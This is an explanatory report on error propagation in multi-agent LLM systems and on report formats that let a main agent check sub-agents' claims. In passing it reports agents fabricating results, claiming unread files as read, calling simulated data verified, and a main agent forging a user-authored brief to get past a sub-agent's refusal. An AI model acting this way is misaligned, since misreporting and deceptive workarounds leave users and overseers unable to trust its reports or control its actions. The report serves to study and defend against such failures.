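Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles. For each run, the researchers recorded where the error began, each point where an agent reused it, and where the failure became visible.

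Errors took a median of five recorded hops from origin to visible failure, with a range of two to eight. They commonly went from a belief to a message to an action, as in the payments example.

Errors usually started early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the 88 runs from the larger of two collections. In 37 of those runs, Wang and colleagues found that the error began before the mistake people had already labelled as decisive, often with a wrong assumption in the plan. Of all 95 errors, 42% were bad decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as the result of a search that no agent had run. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager garbled the task or replaced it with another, so its experts worked on the wrong question.

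In 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a wrong final answer that no agent had written. The recipient would not have known this unless the harness also reported the crash.

### Why noticing an error often changed nothing

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its context but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

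A problem was flagged in 29 runs, often by the orchestrator detecting that the team was stuck in a loop. The usual response was to retry or make a new plan, but no response in any run fully removed the error. According to Wang and colleagues, the new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop.

Suppose a main agent wrongly believes that the mobile app's code is in a folder called "legacy". After its search fails three times, a loop detector prompts it to try something else, so it switches to a different search command but looks in the same folder. The detector correctly detected that the agent was stuck, but not why. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often wouldn't help either. Wang and colleagues judge that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the brief or the stopping rule was faulty, and the restored agent would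 have followed it again.

The finding that no response worked is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent noticed an error and fixed it, the run probably succeeded and was therefore left out. The finding also relies entirely on annotation by a Claude model, and nobody has measured how well that model agrees with human annotators.

A specific correction seems to work better than a general warning. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that telling an agent once which tests failed helped about as much as telling it three times that something was wrong. Restarting the agent from the same state without a message didn't help.

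Even a specific correction can fail if the receiving agent doesn't act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated security incident in which the lead agent had isolated the wrong machine. An analyst agent identified the right one, cited the record that proved it, and asked the lead to isolate that machine. The lead replied that it couldn't authorise the change and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own report. The paper calls this "detection without consequence". A harness could prevent it by keeping the incident open until someone resolves the conflict.

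### Why a main agent believes a report

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often main agents accept false reports in everyday use, but there are signs that it's common. In MS-Eval, for example, bad outputs passed from agent to agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of its alignment section by another Claude model with access to internal records. The review mentions preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but gave no rate.

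The most basic reason a main agent misses errors in a report is that it can't see the sub-agent's work. The report also arrives in the same place as search results and test output, so its position doesn't mark it as another model's opinion.

A false report can also sound as confident as a true one. Advani's judges were poor at telling the two apart even when they had the whole record, and a main agent usually has only the final message.

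A sub-agent's name can make its reports seem more authoritative than they are. A "security expert" may be the same model as the main agent with an extra line in its prompt. CaptainAgent gives its agents expert roles, but 39% of its failures in Wang and colleagues' sample still began with a fabrication. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that labels identifying the model behind a sub-agent can also affect which sub-agent a main agent trusts.

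The briefs that sub-agents receive can also be false. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a sub-agent refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent and not from the user. The main agent, Fable 5.1, then started a new sub-agent with a brief that falsely claimed to be from the user and to post a review the user had written. A software check blocked the action, and Anthropic says such behaviour is rare.

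Finally, checking costs something. If a sub-agent read forty files to save room in the main agent's context, reading them again would cancel the saving. Let *p* be the chance that the report is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong report, and *c* the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worthwhile if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

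If *p* is 7%, the share of false claims on tau2-bench, a test that catches every error is worth running when the loss from an uncaught error would be more than about 14 times the cost of the test, *c*. If the check catches only 13% of errors, like the best judge in the review example, the loss has to be about 110 times the cost. So a main agent may sensibly accept a report on a minor question without checking it, but it should run the test build before it retires a payments library. Reports that let the agent check one claim at a time would lower *c*, so more of them would be worth checking.

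### Asking another agent

The main agent could give the same question to a second sub-agent and see whether the answers match. How much a match is worth depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time:

| When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of the time (independent errors) | 1.2% |
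| 60% of the time | 6.5% |
| Every time | 10% |

Copies of one model are probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top, because they have the same training and, if they get the same brief, are missing the same facts. Two copies told to "check whether anything still uses the old one" could both search the website's repository and agree that nothing does.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, about twice the rate expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of models used as judges were about equally correlated whether or not the models came from the same provider.

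A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

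*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can select correct answers better than a model trained to grade each reasoning step. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ, and a vote can't catch an error when all the models give the same wrong answer.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when agreement guarantees a correct answer. Suppose the most popular wrong answer never gets more than 1/*L* of all the wrong answers, where *L* now measures how spread out the errors are. No wrong answer can then have more than 1/*L* of the total, so any answer with a larger share must be right. A simple majority is enough when *L* = 2, but no amount of agreement is enough when *L* = 1, meaning every error is the same. On questions where the most popular answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67%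 to 75%.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *L* is always 1. "Does anything still use the library?" is therefore a bad question for a vote. Asking for a list of every use is better, because there are many ways to get a list wrong, so two lists are less likely to match by accident. But two agents that search the same single repository will still both return an empty list.

A main agent can also ask a second agent to review the first one's work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that models reviewing finished code barely beat chance. That seems to conflict with Cognition's good results from a reviewing agent, but the tasks may be different, since a reviewer can find real bugs without being able to judge whether the whole program does what the user wanted. Reviewers may also favor work by related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly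 more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

A second agent is most useful when it looks at different evidence. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the first agent had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of their 95 runs, more than any other control they considered. They didn't rerun the systems to test this. For the payments search, one agent told to list all the company's repositories and check for any the first agent missed would be more useful than five agents repeating the original search.

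## Report formats that can be checked

Using a second agent to check a report takes extra compute, and the main agent can do much of the checking itself if the report includes details it can test. If the report contains only the claim "Nothing uses the old library", the main agent must either accept it or repeat the whole search. If the sub-agent also lists the commands it ran and the places it searched, the main agent can check the claim in parts, often by opening one file or rerunning one command.

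### The fields and how to check them

Seven fields cover most of what a main agent needs:

| Field | Fault it can expose | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome: done, partly done, blocked or stopped by a limit | Unfinished work that looks finished | Compare it with the harness's record of how the run ended |
| Each claim with its evidence | Invented or misread findings | Open the passage or the file and line, or rerun the command |
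| Observation or inference | A guess presented as a finding | See whether the evidence states the claim directly |
| Assumptions made | A misunderstood brief | Compare them with the user's request |
| What was searched and what was not | Gaps in coverage | Compare the places searched with an independent list |
| Changes made | Overreach | Compare the files or database before and after |
| Open questions | Problems the sub-agent noticed but couldn't resolve | Answer them or start another task |

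The harness usually records how a run ended. In Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, the software marks a sub-agent's result as truncated if the sub-agent used up its turns. According to the company's *Subagent Delegation*, this lets the main agent tell whether the sub-agent completed the task or ran out of budget. But a harness can't classify every ending. The company's *Subagent Lifecycle API* lists states for success, failure, interruption, cancellation and "unknown", but none for a task that is blocked or partly done. A sub-agent that couldn't open the mobile app's repository may still finish its run normally, so it has to report the obstacle itself, ideally with all four parts of the blocker record.

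The right evidence depends on the claim. A fact from a document needs the source and the exact passage, a fact about code needs the file and line, and a search or test result needs the command and its output. SearchSwarm's rule that sub-agents cite their sources helps, but a link to a long document saves the main agent little work if it still has to find the relevant sentence.

The main agent can check an observation, such as "the search returned no matches", by repeating the search. To check an inference drawn from it, such as "nothing uses the library", the main agent also has to consider what else could explain the observation. In this case, the sub-agent may have misspelled the library's name, or a program may assemble the name while it runs.

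Like a brief, a report can state only the assumptions its writer noticed. Its list of places not searched can likewise include only those the sub-agent thought of. The list of places the sub-agent did search is more dependable, because the harness can compile it from the tool calls and the main agent can notice a missing place that the sub-agent couldn't.

Software can also record many of the changes. Hermes can give each sub-agent its own working copy of the code, then report how many commits the sub-agent made and whether it left uncommitted edits. If that inspection fails, Hermes marks the numbers as defaults, so the main agent doesn't mistake a failed check for "no changes". The inspection doesn't cover emails or uploads. Hermes's tool instructions, in a copy posted on the Chinese developer site CSDN, describe sub-agents' summaries as "SELF-REPORTS, not verified facts" and instruct the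 main agent to request a web address, ID or file path for such actions and look at the result itself.

The list of open questions is the hardest field to check, because an empty list could mean that everything is settled or that the sub-agent didn't look for problems.

### A full report on the old library

Suppose the old payments library is called `oldpay`, and the main agent sends the original one-line brief but requires all seven fields. The sub-agent makes the same mistake as before and searches only the website's repository. It could return this:

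| Field | Report |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | Done |
| Claim 1 (observation) | No file mentions `oldpay`. Evidence: `grep -ri oldpay .` gave no output and exit status 1 |
| Claim 2 (observation) | The list of required packages doesn't include it. Evidence: `package.json`, lines 14–52 |
| Claim 3 (inference) | Nothing uses the old library, based on claims 1 and 2 |
| Assumptions | "Anything" means code in the repository where the task started |
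| Searched | The website's repository, main branch |
| Not searched | Other branches, and any code outside this repository |
| Changes made | None |
| Open questions | None |

The main agent can start with the cheapest checks that might change its decision:

1. It looks up how the run ended. The harness recorded a normal finish well within the turn limit, so nothing contradicts "done".
2. It compares the places searched with the question. The user mentioned a mobile app with its own repository, and that repository isn't on the list. Claim 3 therefore has no support for the company as a whole, and the main agent shouldn't retire the library yet.
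3. It starts a second search in the app's repository. If this finds a use, the question is settled, and the remaining checks on the first report can wait.
4. If the second search finds nothing, the main agent checks that both searches worked. The `grep` command exits with status 1 when it finds no match and 2 when it hits an error, so the status separates an empty result from a failed search. The main agent can also search for the new library's name, which it knows is in the checkout code. If that search finds nothing either, something is wrong with the search.
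5. It tests the inference by removing the library from a test copy and building every product.
6. It checks version control to confirm that the sub-agents changed no files.

Claims 1 and 2 are both true, so a main agent that checked every file and command in the first report but skipped the second step would find no error in them.

That step also needs a reference outside the report. The main agent has the user's remark but may have lost track of it in a long context, so a list of repositories from the company's code-hosting service would be safer. The report must also name the repository, because the dot in the `grep` command means only "the current folder".

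### Testing claims against their sources

A verifier called Sauron follows a similar procedure automatically. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, write each piece of evidence as

*a* = (*x*, *t*, *ℓ*)

where *x* is the claim, *t* is the type of evidence and *ℓ* is its exact location. Software retrieves whatever is at *ℓ*. It compares an exact value directly with the claim. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it, seeing only the claim and the retrieved text, so that earlier reasoning doesn't influence it. If the software can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.

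In one example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies that the report is updated, which is true, but the Amazon total in it is wrong. Sauron retrieves a total of $1,147 from the saved report and $1,832.48 from the account data.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, in which people had judged 2,586 requirements. With GPT-5.6-Sol, Sauron found 97% of the requirements the assistant had failed to meet, and 94% of those it flagged were real failures. In a second test, they planted faults in some runs and left matching runs clean. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. If those rates held for ordinary reports, and 7% of the reports were wrong, about 78% of its alarms would be correct.

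Access to the records wasn't enough to make a verifier accurate. Another system, Agent-as-a-Judge, could also inspect both the final state and the agent's steps, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, was only 0.52 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for Sauron. This may be partly because Agent-as-a-Judge was built for programming tasks.

These results are more encouraging than those for the model judges in Advani's study, but Sauron had an easier task because it checked specific requirements written in advance, an average of 26 per run. It also looked for its own evidence, and cost about $3 per run. When a sub-agent instead picks the evidence for its own report, it can cite a genuine passage and leave out another that contradicts it. The main agent should treat a correct citation only as support for the claim it accompanies, not as a sign that the sub-agent considered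 everything relevant.

Evidence can also show that a result is wrong. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns a finished run into a certificate listing the checks, their evidence and anything unresolved. In one case, a program passed its benchmark but violated a condition stated in the task. The system kept a test that demonstrated the violation, so anyone who doubted the verdict could run it.

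### Which claims to check

Some reports contain too many claims to check them all. Suppose a report has 20 claims, 3 of them are false, and the main agent checks 5 at random. The chance that all five are true is

17/20 · 16/19 · 15/18 · 14/17 · 13/16 ≈ 0.40

so it finds at least one false claim about 60% of the time. In general, with *N* claims of which *k* are false, checking *n* of them finds at least one false claim with probability

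1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This assumes that a check always recognises a false claim.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one of 3 false claims in 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 11 | 93% |

A clean result from five checks is weak evidence, because it would happen 40% of the time even if three claims were false. If only one claim were false, five checks would miss it 75% of the time.

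Random checks also put effort into claims that don't matter to the decision. Suppose the main agent is about to retire the old library, and 18 of the 20 claims describe how the website uses the new one. The other two are that the search of the mobile app finished without errors and that it found no uses of the old library. Whether this is safe depends on those two claims. Five random checks would include both only about 5% of the time, and neither 55% of the time. Checking the two directly takes less work and tests what the main agent needs to know.

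The choice of which claims to check can change what the main agent does next. If a random check finds a wrong line number in the description of the website, the main agent learns that the sub-agent was careless, but not whether it can retire the library. If it reruns the search of the app and finds three uses of the library, it keeps the library. In the earlier inequality, *p* · *d* · *L* > *c*, the loss *L* is close to zero for a claim that wouldn't change the next action, so checking that claim is rarely worthwhile. Which claims are important depends on the action, so if the main agent were writing documentation for the website, it should check the other 18.

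A few random checks are still useful for measuring how reliable a sub-agent is over many reports. But sampling the claims in a report can't show that one is missing, which is another reason to check coverage first.

### Formats in use

Hermes lets the main agent attach a schema to a task, listing the fields an answer must contain and the type of value in each. The sub-agent sees the schema at the start, and software checks the final answer against it. If the answer doesn't fit, the software returns the errors to the sub-agent and gives it one chance to correct them. If that also fails, the main agent still gets the original text, marked as unvalidated. Nous Research explains that the task may have taken an hour, so salvaging the answer is better than running the task again.

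Deep Agents, a framework from LangChain, has a similar option that a developer sets for each sub-agent. If it is set, the main agent always receives valid JSON (a text format with named fields) that matches the schema; otherwise, it receives the sub-agent's last message as written. Deep Agents also reports to the main agent when a sub-agent's model refused the task, which is one kind of blocked task. Both systems leave the choice of fields to the developer, who could require all seven or only a yes or no.

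*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a system for controlling robot arms, has a more definite report format. Each sub-agent handles one subgoal, such as picking up a box, and reports the outcome and the reason for it, its relevant choices and corrections, and any unresolved issues, together with a current image of the scene. The image is probably the most useful part for checking, because the main agent can compare the claim "the box is on the shelf" with a picture of the shelf.

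Lee and colleagues also ran the same tasks with a single agent that kept everything in one context. RobotUse succeeded in 54 of 120 runs and the single agent in 49, a difference that could easily be chance. But the single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens. So short reports seem to have preserved enough information to continue the task. The experiment didn't compare different report fields, so the image may not have contributed to the result.

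The agents still misjudged some outcomes. In one task, they declared that they had finished unstacking cubes when some were still in the original stack. In another, they took the gripper closing as a sign that an object had been turned. The researchers changed the agents' written guidance to require them to check the original stack again and to use the camera to confirm a turn.

MS-Eval leaves the format of each report to the brief, which has to state the expected deliverables and how to judge them. Two versions of its main-agent instructions say "Trust sub-agent outputs that satisfy their return contract." A third tells the main agent to reuse outputs "only when they satisfy their named versioned return contract", and to preserve details such as file paths and sources "without silently reshaping them". This wording is more careful, but the main agent still judges outputs by whether they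 match the agreed format. The versions also differ in other ways, such as the types of sub-agent or whether a planning step comes first, so Ding and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the wording.

The plans that Ding and colleagues wrote by hand have a better safeguard. In one, five sub-agents each read a paper and return a record of its exact ID, where the information came from, and whether anything was missing or contradictory. The main agent then confirms that each of the five assigned IDs appears exactly once. This catches a skipped paper because the main agent had the full list before the work started.

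*Sequential subagents*, from a course at UT Austin, recommends a compact "receipt" with a status, a claim, evidence by file and line, the commands run, open questions, and a link to a longer document. The main agent can reject a receipt that lacks evidence before it does more work on the task.

| Format | What it specifies | What helps the main agent check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes | Any fields the main agent requests | Software's record of how the run ended and what code changed |
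| Deep Agents | Any fields the developer requests | Little beyond the requested fields |
| RobotUse | Outcome, reason, choices, corrections, unresolved issues | A current image of the scene |
| MS-Eval | Whatever the brief requires | Exact file paths and IDs from sub-agents that change files |
| UT Austin's receipt | Status, claim, evidence, commands, open questions | File lines and commands to rerun |

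The receipt has no field for assumptions or for places the sub-agent didn't search. In the payments example, it could therefore list a correct command without showing that the dot in that command didn't cover the missing repository.

### What a schema check proves

A schema check establishes that an answer has the right form. It can confirm that a field called `uses` contains a list, but an empty list passes whether the sub-agent searched every repository or none. In Nous Research's example, a sub-agent sorts three web addresses into "healthy" and "failing". It would pass the check if it put all three under "healthy" without visiting any.

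*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text and a question, and required an answer that followed a schema. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of them had every value right. One model described someone as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The schema check couldn't detect the extra word because the answer had the right fields and types.

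The scoring was strict, and some of these errors would do no harm. "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American", and a list with the right items in the wrong order lost points. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Models that reason first might do better, but the same check would still accept their wrong answers.

Requiring a schema can even make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models and found that enforcing a schema produced more valid outputs, but more of the errors were wrong answers in a valid format. Retrying helps only when the format is invalid, so Hermes's correction step can't fix these wrong answers.

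Schemas are still worth using. A required list of the places searched prompts the sub-agent to report its scope, and a program can immediately compare that list with the expected one.

### Fields that software should fill in

A sub-agent can misreport its own work, as the agents did in the file-review study when they claimed to have read files they never opened. The harness should therefore fill in any report field it can measure, as Hermes does for background processes. When a sub-agent finishes, Hermes stops any process the sub-agent left running, unless the sub-agent handed it to the main agent. Hermes then adds the name of the stopped process to the result, because the sub-agent may have written "the watcher is running", which would now be false.

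*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) goes further with EvidenceNet, a system that checks changes to computer networks. Software outside the agent runs each required query and records the source, the command, whether it succeeded, the complete output and the time. Each requirement also has a rule for how recent the evidence must be. Such a rule could have helped in the database test where a repair worked for less than a second, if it had made the harness repeat the query later. For a connection between two routers, EvidenceNet requires an observation from each end. These records resemble the receipts behind termination certificates and share the weakness of depending on someone to specify the right queries.

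When the software can't fill in a field, the main agent may need the original record. Hermes logs each sub-agent's tool calls and results, and the main agent can open the log to check one claim without loading all of it into its context. Deep Agents can save a sub-agent's history and attach a reference to the result, so the application running the agents can retrieve the history.

### Evidence that better forms change little

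More detailed forms don't necessarily help the next agent do better work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through a task and let another agent take over. The successor received the unfinished code alone or with one of three additions: the full record of earlier steps, free-form notes, or structured notes. The structured notes had fields for changed files, test results, remaining uncertainty and a recommended next step, among others. Software filled in some of the fields and a model wrote the rest. The table gives the share of 181 takeovers that ended with a working solution:

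| Successor | Code only | Free-form notes | Structured notes | Full record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 46.4% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 49.2% |

Structured notes did about as well as free-form ones, and both reduced the successor's steps by 20% to 46%. In one task, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes listed the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the earlier fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while the one with free-form notes succeeded.

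*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, an agent must set two dials as the lamps indicate and press two buttons in the right order before time runs out. The screen shows none of these rules. An agent that isn't told the rules almost always fails, but one that receives a note stating them all in at most 300 characters usually wins.

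The main comparison is between one agent that plays a game eight times and remembers everything, and eight agents that play once each, with each writing a 300-character note for the next. The starting position changes every time, so copying earlier moves doesn't help. The score runs from 0 to 5.

All six models learned less through the chain of notes than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of the single agent's gains from experience, depending on the model.

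Liu then changed what each writer could read and what the next player received. These are GPT-6.1-Sol's average scores over attempts five to eight, on the ten games where it lost the most:

| What the next player receives | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| The same, with a request to revise the previous note | 1.98 |
| The same, with a request to list what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 |
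| A note of the same length, based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |

The single agent scored 4.24, so changing agents didn't lower the score if the new one had the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Access to the record recovered 70% of the loss, while asking for the three-part list recovered none. At 600 characters, the list scored lower than an ordinary note (1.95 against 2.48). Asking writers to mark what they had verified and write down what they couldn't explain didn't help either. At 1,500 characters, those notes scored 3.49, compared with 3.83 for ordinary ones.

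Liu's explanation is that a writer can pass on only what it has worked out. Suppose a lamp blinks once in the first game and the reason becomes clear only after three more games. The first player has no reason to mention the blink, so the later players never learn about it. A field for unexplained observations helps only if the writer realises that the blink needs explaining.

### How far this applies to finished side tasks

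A completed side task is different, and the study measured the difference. GPT-6.1-Sol lost only 0.03 points on the 13 games that the single agent solved within two attempts, compared with 1.01 on the 23 that it solved after the fourth attempt or never. When the writer already had the answer, the note only had to state it. A sub-agent that has found three uses of a library, and knows the file and line of each, is in much the same position.

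A sub-agent also normally writes its report from its own full context, and often has a page or more instead of 300 characters. This avoids most of the repeated summarising. The problem returns if the main agent summarises that report in a new brief and the next sub-agent summarises it again. UT Austin's course advises passing on the original file because, it says, source links, qualifiers and open questions are likely to disappear first.

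The study didn't test whether the fields help a reader catch a false report, which is the main reason to require them. A list of places searched would have exposed the missing mobile repository without making the sub-agent better at searching. Liu's scores measure how well the next player performs, so they don't reflect this benefit. The games are also small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of the same size occur in ordinary work.

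Still, the result is a good reason to expect little from fields that depend on what the sub-agent has noticed. Errors also tended to persist through the chains of notes. When GPT-6.1-Sol stated a rule wrongly in one note, it corrected the error in the next 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time.

Liu's finding applies most directly to side tasks that end partly done or blocked. If a search stopped halfway, a list of the remaining repositories may be enough for the next sub-agent. But if a sub-agent spent 50 turns failing to find the cause of a bug, the clue may be in an output it left out of its report. In that case, the main agent should resume the same sub-agent or give its replacement the full record along with the report.
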